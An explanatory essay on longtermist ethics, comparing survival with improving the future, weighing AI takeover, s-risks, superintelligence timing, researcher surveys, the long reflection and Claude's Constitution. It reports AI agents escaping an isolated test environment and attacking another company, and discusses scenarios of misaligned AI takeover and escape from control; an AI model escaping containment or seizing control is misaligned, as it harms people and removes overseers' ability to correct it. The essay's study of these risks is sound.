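
According to Forethought, if some threats are carried out, a mostly-great future is likely only if value has a low upper limit, the limit applies to the total after bad things are subtracted from good ones, and bad things don't weigh much more heavily than good ones. If threats can be prevented, trade could lead to a future that is close to the best possible on most views with low limits, and it would fall short mainly on views without a limit.

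Forethought doubts that every group would agree to a law that reliably prevented extortion. It also says it hasn't studied threats in much depth. Little public research exists, partly because researchers worry that spreading the ideas could make threats more common. The danger could therefore be much larger or smaller than the essay suggests.

### From under 1% to 5–10%

In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1% of what it could be. His estimate rose to nearly 10% after he encountered some of these arguments about convergence and trade, then fell slightly as he examined them more closely, and he settled on 5–10%. In *Supplement* (MacAskill 2026), he multiplies this kind of estimate by the chance of survival to approximate the future's overall expected value.

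An expected value of 5% could mean a 1 in 20 chance of the best feasible future and a 19 in 20 chance of one worth almost nothing on this scale, so it doesn't imply that the future will probably be 5% as good as it could be. The 5–10% is MacAskill's judgement after weighing the arguments, not a calculated result. His estimate rose from under 1% to nearly 10% and then fell partway back, which shows how sensitive it is to which arguments he has considered.

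Forethought uses rough numbers to argue that pessimism about convergence is a weak reason to seize power, even if you could trust nobody else to bring about the future you want. A person with a billionth of the world's power who increased it a hundredfold would raise the value of the future by only about a millionth of what it would be worth if she had all the power. If people do tend to converge, she could achieve as much by raising humanity's chance of survival by 1 in 100,000, assuming that the future would then be worth 10% of the best. Forethought thinks that someone who devoted her life to the problem could raise that chance by more.

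A more basic objection is that a future worth 5% on this scale could still be wonderful. People in the common-sense utopia would be happy, free and safe, and their lives would be more than 5% as good as a life can be. Most of the missing value would lie in distant galaxies they never thought about.

Moorhouse and MacAskill agree that such futures would be wonderful in absolute terms. Moorhouse has since warned that the percentages can make a future sound barren when it may contain far more joy and discovery than all of history so far. He and MacAskill still think the loss would be real. That depends on whether more resources keep making the future better once everyone has a good life, which is also the point in dispute over permanent disempowerment.

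Another reader asked why anyone should aim for a target that people will probably miss, when they could make steady improvements and end up somewhere very good. Moorhouse replied that the plan that is most valuable in theory isn't always the right one, especially if it risks everything on a small chance of success. He hopes the two approaches will lead to similar steps in practice, such as preventing a few people from gaining too much power. One way to combine them would be to aim for viatopia, a state of society that is on track for a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be.

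## How do these futures weigh against takeover and extinction?

People who want the long-run future to go well can try to make human survival more likely, or they can try to improve the future that survivors would get. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, compares the two with a simple model:

expected value = *S* × *F*.

*S* is the probability that humanity avoids an existential catastrophe this century, and *F* is the average value of the future if it does, on the previous section's scale from extinction (0) to the best feasible future (100%). The model assigns zero value to every future that follows a catastrophe, so those futures add nothing to the sum.

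In MacAskill's main example, *S* is 80% and *F* is 10%, for the reasons given in the previous section, so the expected value is 8%. Removing all risk of catastrophe would raise it to 10%. So would raising *F* to 12.5% without reducing the risk, since 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.1.

The comparison depends on the starting estimates. The first three rows below use MacAskill's numbers, and the last is an invented case for someone who thinks catastrophe is almost certain. A point is 1% of the value of the best feasible future.

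| *S* | *F* | Gain from removing all risk | Gain from raising *F* to 100% | Second gain divided by first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 2 points | 72 points | 36 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.01 points | 98 points | 9,801 |
| 65% | 50% | 17.5 points | 32.5 points | 1.9 |
| 5% | 10% | 9.5 points | 4.5 points | 0.5 |

Multiplying the average risk by the average value of the future can also mislead if dangerous worlds tend to be bad in other ways. MacAskill imagines that our world is equally likely to be well run, with a 2% risk of catastrophe and a future worth 19%, or badly run, with a 38% risk and a future worth 1%. The average risk is still 20%, and the average future is still worth 10%. But 95% of the risk is in the badly run world, so the futures saved by preventing catastrophe would be worth only 1.9% on average. Removing all risk would then gain about 0.4 points, rather than the 2 points found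 by multiplying the averages.

These figures measure only how much there is to gain, but someone deciding what to work on also needs to know how many people already work on each problem and how much progress another person could make. In a supplement written with Philip Trammell, MacAskill guesses that improving the future is 10 to 100 times more neglected than survival. Most people don't want to die, but hardly anyone would pay to ensure that people put distant galaxies to good use. At the US government's valuation of about $10 million per life, Americans would pay over $1 trillion to avoid a 0.1-percentage-point risk of a catastrophe that killed them all.

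But in the supplement, MacAskill and Trammell also guess that improving the future is 10 to 100 times less tractable. One country can build bunkers or fund alignment research alone, whereas rules about AI rights or the ownership of space usually need many governments to agree. MacAskill and Trammell think the two factors roughly cancel out. They admit that they once thought work on AI takeover was nearly hopeless, and that years of research proved them wrong.

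If the three ranges are taken at face value, ensuring survival could be about five times as valuable as improving the future, or improving the future could be nearly 100,000 times as valuable as ensuring survival. MacAskill concludes only that the two are at least "in the same ballpark", and guesses like these can't support much more than that.

### If an AI civilisation is worth something

The simple product works badly for AI takeover, because the civilisation the AI systems then built might have some value. MacAskill counts a future as a catastrophe only if its value is within 0.1 percentage points of zero. A takeover that led to a civilisation worth 5% would therefore count as "survival", even if every human died. He accepts that this is unintuitive.

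It's clearer to give the AI civilisation its own term. If *q* is the chance of takeover, *h* the value of a human-led future and *a* the value of the AI civilisation, and nothing else can go wrong, then

expected value = (1 − *q*)*h* + *qa*,

and preventing takeover gains *q*(*h* − *a*). As an illustration, suppose that *q* is 15% and *h* is 10%.

| Value of the AI civilisation | Expected value with the risk of takeover | Gain from preventing takeover |
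|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.5% | 1.5 points |
| 5% | 9.25% | 0.75 points |
| 20% | 11.5% | −1.5 points |

Someone who thought the three values equally likely would expect prevention to gain 0.25 points. That is far less than 1.5, because the possibility of a very good AI civilisation offsets much of the danger of a worthless one.

Raising the value of the AI civilisation from 0 to 5% would gain 0.75 points, the same as halving the chance of takeover. MacAskill thinks some people should work on raising this value. Developers could choose goals for their AI systems that would still lead to a fairly good future if the systems escaped control. Very few people work on this now, partly because it means planning for a future in which AI has already taken over.

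The last row doesn't justify letting a takeover happen. The sum leaves out the people the AI systems might kill, and it depends on a guess about a civilisation that nobody can inspect in advance. Anyone who expects AI successors to do better than humans could also wait and argue for a voluntary handover.

### Who would come after us

Human extinction might not leave our part of the universe empty either. MacAskill thinks there is a more than 50% chance that another species would rebuild civilisation and, if none did, about a 50% chance that aliens would settle the region.

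His Forethought essay on lasting effects gives a 75% reduction in the value of preventing extinction as an example. The essay doesn't show the arithmetic, but his two estimates lead to this figure. The chance that nobody takes our place is about 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%. If those who replaced us would do as well as humans on average, preventing extinction makes a difference only in that quarter of cases.

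The result depends heavily on the assumption that newcomers would do equally well. If a human future is worth 10%, extinction loses 2.5 points when the newcomers' future would also be worth 10%, loses 6.25 points when it would be worth 5%, and gains 5 points when it would be worth 20%. The type of disaster also matters, because one that sterilised the Earth would leave only the aliens, and the reduction would be about 50%.

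By this reasoning, some takeovers are much worse than extinction. A superintelligence whose only goal was to make paperclips would probably keep the Earth for itself and settle space, leaving no room for another species and less for aliens. If it kept everyone else out, the universe would lose the full 10 points instead of 2.5. MacAskill and Trammell make a similar point about aliens, whom a worthless AI civilisation might partly displace.

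Nobody can check the two estimates. Technological civilisation has arisen once on Earth, which is weak evidence of how often it would arise again, and nobody has observed aliens. But someone who is sure that extinction would leave the universe empty for ever is assuming an estimate of zero, which is at least as hard to defend.

### Futures worse than extinction

Some futures could contain so much misery that an empty universe would be better. A cruel dictator might live for a million years, rival powers might carry out threats to torture digital minds, or a careless civilisation might create trillions of minds that suffer while they work. Researchers call the risk of suffering on an astronomical scale an s-risk.

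In the simple model, MacAskill includes these futures in *F* rather than giving them a separate term, and he assumes that *F* is positive overall. Because *F* is an average, it can be fairly high even if some of the possible futures are terrible. Suppose, with invented numbers, that survival brings a 90% chance of a future worth 12 points and a 10% chance of one with 8 points of suffering. If a point of suffering cancels exactly one point of happiness, *F* is 10.8 − 0.8, or 10 points, the same as in his main example.

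Many people think that terrible suffering matters more than equally intense happiness. If each point of suffering counts *w* times as much, then

*F* = 10.8 − 0.8*w*.

In unpublished work, MacAskill estimates that *w* should be about 4 to 10 for someone who is unsure which moral view is right. *F* would then fall to 7.6 points at *w* = 4 and 2.8 points at *w* = 10. If *w* is above 13.5, *F* is negative, and a higher chance of survival lowers the expected value in the model instead of raising it.

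Even people who are optimistic on average might face this problem in particular cases. The badly run world described above, where most of the preventable catastrophes would happen, may also be the one where people make and carry out threats. MacAskill and Trammell acknowledge that rescuing such a world could do more harm than good on some moral views.

MacAskill takes s-risks seriously, and says they may be the top priority under some values. He currently suspects, though he's "far from certain", that making good futures better is more important, because he expects people to miss opportunities for happiness more often than they create misery, and because researchers have struggled to find reliable ways to reduce s-risks. The second reason could quickly stop applying if someone found a method that worked.

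### How moral views rank the outcomes

Moral views disagree even about which of these futures is best. Four invented cases make the disagreement easier to see:

- In the takeover, a misaligned superintelligence painlessly kills everyone and fills space with machinery that feels nothing.
- Under benign control, a superintelligence that most people voted for gives humanity long and happy lives in the solar system.
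- In the dictatorship, one ruler seizes the solar system, lets most people live tolerably and tortures his opponents.
- In the succession, every person freely agrees to hand over power to digital minds. People live as long and as well as they would under benign control, and the digital minds, most of them happy, fill thousands of galaxies.

| Future | Happiness | Suffering | Total utilitarian | Suffering-focused | Person-affecting | Rights-based |
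|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover | 0 | 0 | 4th | 1st | 4th | 4th |
| Benign control | 100 | 1 | 2nd | 2nd | Joint 1st | 2nd |
| Dictatorship | 40 | 20 | 3rd | 3rd | 3rd | 3rd |
| Succession | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 1st | 4th | Joint 1st | 1st |

A total utilitarian judges an outcome by its total happiness minus its total suffering, regardless of whose they are. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) discusses a passage of *Superintelligence* in which Bostrom considers what would follow if only pleasure mattered morally. A superintelligence would then have strong moral reasons to turn as much matter as possible into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram. Human brains are poor at this, so it would kill us all. A total utilitarian who cares about pleasure alone would have to regard that takeover as a success.

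The suffering-focused view in the table counts only suffering, so it ranks the takeover best and the succession worst. Only 1% of the digital minds' experience is bad, but there are so many of them that their total suffering is 10,000 times that of people under benign control. Someone can rank the outcomes this way and still believe that killing people is wrong.

A milder version of the view counts happiness but gives suffering extra weight. At MacAskill's weights of 4 to 10, the succession still ranks first and benign control second, but the dictatorship scores between −40 and −160, below the takeover. People who care about both happiness and suffering could therefore fear a permanent tyranny more than extinction.

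The person-affecting view in the table counts only the interests of people alive now. It ranks benign control and the succession equally because those people do equally well in both, and what happens in other galaxies doesn't count. A takeover could also rank higher on this view without being any more legitimate. If the machines kept everyone alive in comfort but took the rest of the universe, as in permanent disempowerment, existing people would be much better off than under the dictator.

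On a rights-based view, it matters how each future came about. The succession ranks first because everyone agreed to it, whereas some people must live under benign control despite having opposed it. If a bare majority had imposed the succession, it could rank below benign control, even with the same happiness and suffering. Some people who take rights seriously would refuse to rank futures at all, because they think morality is about how we should act. MacAskill suspects that they still need some idea of better and worse, if only to say that a trillion tortured people would be worse than a billion slightly unhappy ones.

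Benign control never ranks below second in these examples, so it might appeal to someone unsure which view is right. But the total utilitarian scores the succession nearly a million points higher, so the succession would rank first under a method that takes the size of such gaps into account.

### When people alive now would want superintelligence

A person-affecting view also changes how much risk seems worth taking, because people alive now will die without better medicine. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence might learn to cure disease and reverse ageing.

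His simplest model gives people an average of 40 more years without superintelligence. With it, they would face the same yearly risk of death as healthy 20-year-olds do now, which works out at about 1,400 years. If launching it immediately carries a probability *x* of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

or when *x* is below about 97%. This threshold depends heavily on the assumed medical progress. If superintelligence gave people only 20 extra years, for a total of 60, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

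Choosing between an immediate launch and none at all leaves out the option of waiting while researchers make AI safer. Suppose that people die at a yearly rate *m*<sub>0</sub> before the launch and *m*<sub>1</sub> after a successful one, and that research reduces the risk of catastrophe at a steady proportional rate *k*. To maximise life expectancy, people should launch once the risk is no higher than

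(*m*<sub>0</sub> − *m*<sub>1</sub>) / (*m*<sub>0</sub> + *k*).

With Bostrom's life expectancies and an invented starting risk of 50%, this gives the following results.

| Yearly cut in the risk | Launch once the risk is at or below | Best delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None |
| 10% | 19% | About 9 years |
| 90% | 1% | About 20 months |

Bostrom finds that the best delay is usually less than ten years in the cases he considers, unless the starting risk is very high and safety improves slowly. If safety research makes little difference, people die during the wait and the risk barely falls. People don't have to wait long if the research works very quickly.

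He adds that people should wait somewhat longer if they value each extra year less as their lives get longer. Caring less about the distant future also favours waiting, unless life after superintelligence would be much better than life now, in which case impatient people would want it sooner. Researchers may learn fastest once they can study the finished system, so he often favours moving quickly until it exists and then pausing for a few months or years before using it widely.

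People would disagree about when to launch superintelligence, because a dying 80-year-old can't wait as long for a safer launch as a healthy 20-year-old can. Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worst off would usually bring the date forward, because the sick, the old and the poor have less to lose. Someone who thinks seventy years is a full life would conclude the opposite, since the young would then have the strongest claim to protection. Bostrom rejects this view, arguing that people tire of old age mainly because of illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might end.

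The paper's largest omission is that it doesn't count people who aren't yet alive. If only humanity's long-run survival counts, ordinary deaths are no longer a reason to avoid delay, but other threats to the species are. Suppose those threats carry a 0.1% risk of extinction each year, and research again cuts a 50% AI risk by 10% a year. The best delay is then about 38 years instead of 9. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, similarly concludes that delay tends to reduce the total risk if AI is dangerous relative to all other existential risks combined, and tends to increase it otherwise.

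In his introduction to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says he set aside the interests of future generations to keep the paper short, and that they matter to any overall judgement. A reply in the paper's LessWrong discussion, apparently also his, adds that he wouldn't endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, but thinks it could be one part of a more complicated ethics. Critics worry about how others will use the argument. The mathematician Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads the paper as a case for accelerating AI, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances.

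The model may be more useful for predicting what powerful people will do than for deciding what humanity should do. According to the post *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, selfish actors who value their own survival should accept greater risks than would be rational for humanity. Better safety techniques could then backfire by prompting an earlier launch. An ageing president who would tolerate a 20% risk might hold back while the risk was 30%, but launch at once if a new technique cut it to 15%, even though ten more years of research could have cut it to 2%.

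Bostrom doesn't recommend any policy, partly because a badly designed pause could be worse than none. It might drive research into secret or military projects, and its enforcers might build a system of control that outlasted it. If computers kept improving during the pause, AI could also advance suddenly and dangerously when it ended.

### What AI researchers expect

Estimates of the chance of catastrophe often come from surveys of AI researchers. The best-known series is by the research group AI Impacts, whose founder says in its *FAQ* that she ran the survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Researchers answered the latest round in December 2024, but the results came out only in September 2026.

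*Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), from the Hungarian news site Portfolio, describes an AI Impacts survey sent to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and the analysis covers 1,580 of them. On the general question of how likely future AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, the median answer was 10% and the mean 18.3%. When AI Impacts combined three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10% and 26% gave at least 25%. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* reports that the 25th percentile answer was only 1%, and concludes that the field can't agree on anything.

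If all those catastrophic outcomes are worth nothing, the median answer implies an *S* of 90% and the mean an *S* of about 82%. If *F* is 10%, raising it to 11.1% (using the median) or 12.2% (using the mean) would be worth as much as removing all the risk. But many researchers didn't reply, and staff at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less. The answers are also nearly two years old and predate July 2026, when OpenAI's agents got out of an isolated test environment and attacked the company Hugging Face, as SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes.

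Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports on a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. People with very different estimates of the risk can hold this policy view.

The median doubled between the 2023 round and the next, while the mean rose by only about two points. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) describes the 2023 round, which surveyed 2,778 researchers. Of these, 1,321 answered a question about AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their median answer was 5% and their mean 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected to the framing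 of the 2023 question. DailyAI reports that 68.3% of respondents thought good outcomes from superhuman AI more likely than bad ones, although 48% of these optimists saw at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome.

Answers also vary with who responds. The audience at a public event at Harvard gave an average estimate of 50.5% beforehand, on a slightly different question. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* summarises a newspaper's questionnaire to 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk before 2050. Three mathematics professors put it at 60–80%, others called it low, and some said nobody knows enough to estimate it.

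In an older survey, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) asked four groups of experts about good outcomes as well as bad. They ran it in 2012 and 2013, and 170 of about 550 people replied. Respondents assumed that machines could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person, then divided 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity.

| Long-run effect | All respondents | The 100 most-cited AI researchers (29 replied) |
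|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 24% | 20% |
| On balance good | 28% | 40% |
| More or less neutral | 17% | 19% |
| On balance bad | 13% | 13% |
| Extremely bad (existential catastrophe) | 18% | 8% |

The most-cited researchers were less worried about catastrophe than people who had attended conferences on general AI, who gave it a 24% chance. Two of the four groups had attended conferences that Müller or Bostrom organised. These groups were more likely to reply, so they count for more in the overall average.

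This question is closer to *F* than the AI Impacts question is, because it separates a good future from an extremely good one. But it doesn't define "extremely good". A respondent could have chosen that option with a peaceful and prosperous Earth in mind, which Moorhouse and MacAskill might score at well under 10%.

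## How could the long-run order be kept open to revision?

Moral views differ so much about which future is best that some philosophers would rather postpone the choice. They hope for a society that is safe, keeps learning, and does nothing irreversible until it has good reason to. Such a society would also have to stop anyone from making the choice early, which may be the hardest part.

### The long reflection

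Toby Ord made the best-known proposal in *The Precipice*. According to *What is existential security*, an online post about the book, he wants humanity to go through three phases. Humanity would first reach existential security, where the risk of existential catastrophe is low and stays low. It would then use a safe and stable period, the long reflection, to work out what is valuable. It would start trying to achieve its potential only after that. Security comes first because even a small yearly risk, if it never falls, makes catastrophe almost certain in the end.

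MacAskill described a similar plan in 2018, in interviews collected in *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020). He imagined perhaps ten billion people spending 10,000 years debating what is valuable, with "as little locked in as possible". They could still pursue things that seem good on almost any moral view, such as greater intelligence, empathy and knowledge of the world. He thought it would be reckless to tell very capable AI systems to work out what is right and then do it, because that would give up other options. The systems could offer arguments while people made the judgements, at least at first.

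Hanson (2021) points out in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea* that proposed lengths for a long reflection range from a few centuries to millions of years. If the Earth stays habitable for another billion years, a reflection of 10,000 years would take up one part in 100,000 of the time left. The same fraction of an eighty-year life is about seven hours.

Ord later said, in the online discussion of Wei Dai's *The Long (Self-)Correction*, that he meant the reflection to come before superintelligence, because people don't have to take the risk of building it. He doesn't want the reflection to have a formal structure, and expects philosophy, politics and religion to carry on in their usual messy way. MacAskill's early sketches are less clear about the timing, since one of them has obedient AI systems already running the economy.

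Dai doubts that time to think would be enough. In his view, people are bad at philosophy and long-term strategy, don't realise how bad they are, compete for status and are easy to manipulate. They could therefore go wrong early in the reflection, or end it too soon out of overconfidence, so he doesn't think they can be secure until they have largely corrected these flaws. Ord replies that people should deal with the current emergencies before they begin to reflect, and that later traps would probably develop slowly enough to avoid. His evidence is three thousand years of moral progress. But for nearly all of that time nobody had the technology to make a mistake permanent, so this progress is weak evidence of how people would behave once they had it.

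### Viatopia

MacAskill now uses the broader idea of viatopia, which his essay *Viatopia* (Forethought, January 2026) describes as a stopping place on the way to a near-best future. He compares it to a good education, which helps a teenager who has no idea what to do with her life. The long reflection is one proposal for a viatopia. Others might be much shorter, because superintelligence could do a great deal of thinking in very little time.

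The newsletter version, Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, adds an exact definition of a viatopia as a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible future. A society with a 60% chance of the best feasible future and a 40% chance of extinction would qualify, with a score of 0.6, but a perfectly safe society that was certain to end up at 0.2 would not. This may seem odd to anyone who expects a viatopia to be safe. For people who reject such scores, MacAskill suggests a different test, which requires a very high chance of a near-best future and a very low chance of an astronomically bad one. The first society would fail this test because its chance of a near-best future is only 60%.

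MacAskill contrasts viatopia with two older approaches. Utopian planners choose an ideal society and aim for it, but their descendants have usually been appalled by the choice. The philosopher Karl Popper preferred "piecemeal engineering", fixing the most urgent problems one at a time. MacAskill thinks this gives too little guidance when many huge problems arrive at once, and may favour quick gains over long-term ones.

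Suppose a company offers to end a deadly disease within a year if the government gives it permanent control of every hospital. A utopian planner would check whether company-run hospitals belong in the ideal society. Someone solving one problem at a time might accept, because the disease is urgent. Someone aiming for viatopia would also want the cure, but would insist that the government be able to take the hospitals back.

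*Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think* (Wiblin, 2026) includes another comparison, to the convention that drafted the US Constitution. MacAskill wants to lock in a process that allows for deliberation and experiment, not a particular outcome.

The researcher Lukas Gloor argues, in an article excerpted by MichaelA, that keeping options open helps least in the futures where people are most likely to use those options well. If careful and compassionate people control the future, they will probably avoid the worst outcomes anyway. Gloor expects most future suffering to come from cases where things go wrong unexpectedly and such people never gain control. Keeping options open does little good in those cases because these people have no power to use them, so it isn't enough for humanity to survive and hope that its descendants choose well.

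### Ways to avoid deciding too soon

A rushed law does less harm if it expires automatically. Forethought suggests that major new laws and institutions should lapse after a set period, perhaps 20 years or the time it takes AI systems to do a set amount of computation, unless people renew them. Thomas Jefferson went further in a letter to James Madison, arguing that every constitution and law naturally expires after 19 years because the earth belongs to the living generation.

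Founding agreements can be made temporary, as they were for Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. Its members started to negotiate permanent agreements after five years, and these came into force four years later. The temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

Expiry dates could stop a first guess about AI rights, or about who runs an international AI project, from becoming permanent through inertia. But somebody has to enforce them. Intelsat could never have overpowered its members, whereas a project that controlled superintelligence might be able to ignore its own deadline. Expiry dates also end good rules as well as bad ones. If a ban on torturing digital minds lapsed every 19 years unless renewed, its opponents would only have to block one renewal. Expiry dates are therefore safer for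 rules that grant power than for rules that limit it.

Forethought also proposes delaying claims to resources in space, because whoever takes them first might keep them forever. Governments could ban such claims outright or agree on a trigger, such as the space economy reaching 1% of the size of the Earth's. They could also require international agreement before anyone travels beyond the solar system. That requirement might face little opposition now, while few officials expect anyone to try. A delay would also stop one country from using the Sun's energy, about a billion times what reaches the Earth, to outgrow all the others without a war. The delay would have to hold without exception, because nobody could call back a fleet of tiny spacecraft travelling at close to the speed of light.

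Dividing control of AI development would stop any one group from deciding the future alone. Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan each control essential or nearly essential parts of the advanced chip supply chain, which should give them bargaining power in the early stages of an intelligence explosion. Forethought would like allied democracies to strengthen that position or join a shared project to build AGI.

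MacAskill told Wiblin that any one democracy has a reasonable chance of becoming authoritarian during the transition, but that five are unlikely to all do so. Suppose each has an independent 20% chance. The chance that all five become authoritarian is only 1 in 3,125, but the chance that at least one does is 67%. The coalition would therefore need a way for four members to restrain the fifth. The chances might not be independent, since the same AI systems would put pressure on all five governments. MacAskill admits there is "a huge tension" between wanting to spread power and proposing a project that would hold so much of it.

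A slower transition, which many AI researchers favoured in the 2026 survey, would give people more time to set up these arrangements while several groups could still refuse a bad deal. Forethought suggests that the United States and China could each pledge to limit how much new power generation they build each year. Each could see whether the other was keeping its pledge and respond if it wasn't. A country with a clear lead could also slow down alone, for instance by not pooling its companies' computers. Pooling them would quickly give the largest training runs about three times as much computing power. Slowing down would not by itself keep the long-run order open to revision, because rulers could use the extra years to entrench themselves.

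### Leaving superintelligence unbuilt

People could keep more options open by not building superintelligence, at least for now. Aguirre (2025) argues for this in *Keep the Future Human*. He wants governments to prevent systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and intelligence at or above the level of the most capable humans. Governments would track large-scale computing and set hard caps on how much computing developers may use to train and run AI. Developers of the most dangerous systems would be strictly liable for any harm and would have to guarantee safety before building them. Companies could still make "Tool AI" for medicine, science and education, as long as people could control it.

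Aguirre doesn't insist on a permanent ban. He accepts that humanity might one day choose to build wise and powerful benefactors, but only deliberately, as a whole, and once it knows how to do so safely.

Building Tool AI instead of AGI has a clear advantage over building superintelligence slowly, since people can later decide to build superintelligence but may be unable to get rid of it once they have. It would also deal with lock-in, because the argument that AI could hold an order in place for millions of years assumes AGI. A dictator could still misuse Tool AI for surveillance, but he would need human officials and soldiers.

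The ban would be difficult to maintain because it would have to hold everywhere. Aguirre thinks governments could enforce it because only a handful of companies make specialised AI chips. But as software improves, AI systems need less computing to reach a given level of ability. If the amount needed halved every year, then after ten years a fixed cap would allow systems as capable as those that once needed about 1,000 times the cap. Regulators would have to keep lowering the cap and inspecting more computers.

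While they waited, people would also go without the cures that superintelligence might find. Aguirre expects tools to provide the benefits without AGI. If he's wrong, many people alive now would die because of the wait.

### Who writes the rules for AI models?

Anthropic has already published rules that bear on lock-in. Its *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes the values and behaviour it intends for its AI model, Claude, and plays a crucial part in training the model. Anthropic calls the document the final authority on its vision for Claude, but admits that Claude might not always live up to that vision.

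*Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article from the California Law Review, quotes a passage that says Claude should refuse to help concentrate power in illegitimate ways, "even if the request comes from Anthropic itself", just as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. If the training works, this could restore some of the protection that societies lose when machines replace soldiers and officials. But Claude would have to judge what is illegitimate, and Anthropic trains that judgement. The rule could stop an executive who gives the current model an order, but it does much less to stop a company that trains the next model on a different text.

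The rules also affect whose values people hear. MacAskill would have AI systems care broadly about others without promoting a particular moral view. He told Wiblin that a handful of AI companies now decide how such systems use their discretion. Forethought expects companies to want predictable and uncontroversial moral judgements, which favour the status quo. Millions of people could then get similar moral advice without anyone intending to make them think alike.

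*Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* argues that it is far too early for Anthropic to make the constitution hard to amend, since it is "at best a second draft". Others are more concerned about who can amend it. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, leaves open whether outside examiners will ever have meaningful authority to change it. Klaassen and Schroeder (2026) warn that constitutional language may obscure who has power over AI behaviour and who is accountable for it. The Oversight Board's *Claude's Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight* calls for limits on power and protection of fundamental rights.

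These criticisms are compatible. Anthropic must be able to correct mistakes quickly, but a rule against concentrated power is weak if the company it restrains can rewrite it alone. One compromise would let Anthropic change most of the text freely and give an outside body the right to delay changes to that rule.

### Can a society lock in its own openness?

All these measures need an institution to enforce them. It must be able to stop a general, a company or a majority from locking in the long-run order for as long as that danger lasts, and with that much power it could also lock in the order itself.

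A world constitution could make only its amendment procedure permanent and let two-thirds of voters change any other rule. This would seem to prevent any mistake from lasting for ever.

Suppose a constitution's drafters make only one rule permanent, which lets two-thirds of voters change any other rule. Thirty years later, two-thirds of voters take the vote away from everyone who criticises the government. The procedure is unchanged, but the government's opponents can never win again. To prevent this, the drafters would have needed many more permanent rules, protecting the right to vote, free speech, honest counting and control of the police robots. A ruling party that interfered with any of these could make the procedure meaningless.

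Making more rules permanent has its own dangers. If the drafters permanently limited the vote to people with human parents, digital minds would never get it. But if a majority could change who has the vote, it could exclude anyone it liked. The two-thirds threshold might also be a mistake. If slightly more than a third of voters owned digital minds, those voters could block emancipation for ever, because nobody could lower the threshold.

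Some decisions can't be undone even with a perfect amendment procedure. If voters approve the settlement of every reachable galaxy, their children can repeal the law, but the ships will already have left. Exempting the amendment procedure from amendment therefore doesn't keep every decision reversible, and it prevents later generations from correcting flaws in the procedure itself.

A better rule would let people change the procedure, but only slowly. Suppose they vote on it every 20 years, and a change takes effect only after winning several votes in a row. In this invented example, a proposal to abolish openness for good has a 5% chance of winning each vote, and a badly needed reform has a 50% chance, regardless of earlier results.

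| Wins in a row needed | Chance that openness ends within 1,000 years | Average wait for the reform |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92% | 40 years |
| 2 | 11% | 120 years |
| 3 | 0.6% | 280 years |

Requiring a win in a second vote makes openness much safer, but people have to live with a bad procedure for another 80 years on average. In reality the votes wouldn't be independent, because whoever won the first could spend the next 20 years making sure they win the second.

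Even the three-vote rule would have about a 45% chance of failing over 100,000 years. An order that stayed open to revision for ever would need the kind of extreme stability that makes lock-in frightening. A long reflection needs less stability, because it only has to last until people know enough to choose. One reader of MacAskill's essay wanted a viatopia "all the way down", which would never settle on a final answer and so would need that extreme stability.

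Procedures can also become entrenched without any rule to protect them. Most democracies still let voters choose only one candidate, although researchers have known of better methods for decades. Forethought explains that procedures are hard to change because changing them shifts the balance of power. The people who set up the first institutions after superintelligence may therefore have more influence over later votes than they intend.

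### World government, variety and public support

Hanson objects that a long reflection would need something close to a world government. As quoted in *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, an online discussion of his post, he argues that many small local choices add up within decades to changes that would be impractical to reverse. In his view, preventing such changes for centuries would take far more intrusive coordination than preventing nuclear war or a pandemic.

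One participant replied that people could make changes that were very hard to reverse, as long as reversal was possible in principle. Another answered that if reversal can be arbitrarily hard, it isn't clear that anything except extinction is irreversible. Ord has a better reply, which is that Hanson is attacking a straw man, because the long reflection would delay only radical steps, such as building superintelligence or spreading through the galaxy. A treaty on a few such activities wouldn't have to control how people work, marry or worship. But inspectors would need access to computers in every country, and over thousands of years the small changes Hanson describes could erode people's willingness to keep the treaty.

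Stocker argues in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* that the plan would have people make major decisions before the reflection that is supposed to guide them. For example, ending the danger of nuclear war might require a world government or a single power with all the weapons. He adds that 500 generations would have to give up gains for the sake of distant descendants, while anyone who defected might win control of the galaxy. He thinks only authoritarian institutions could prevent this. A temporary agreement between several powers would settle less in advance than a world government, but it would also be easier to break.

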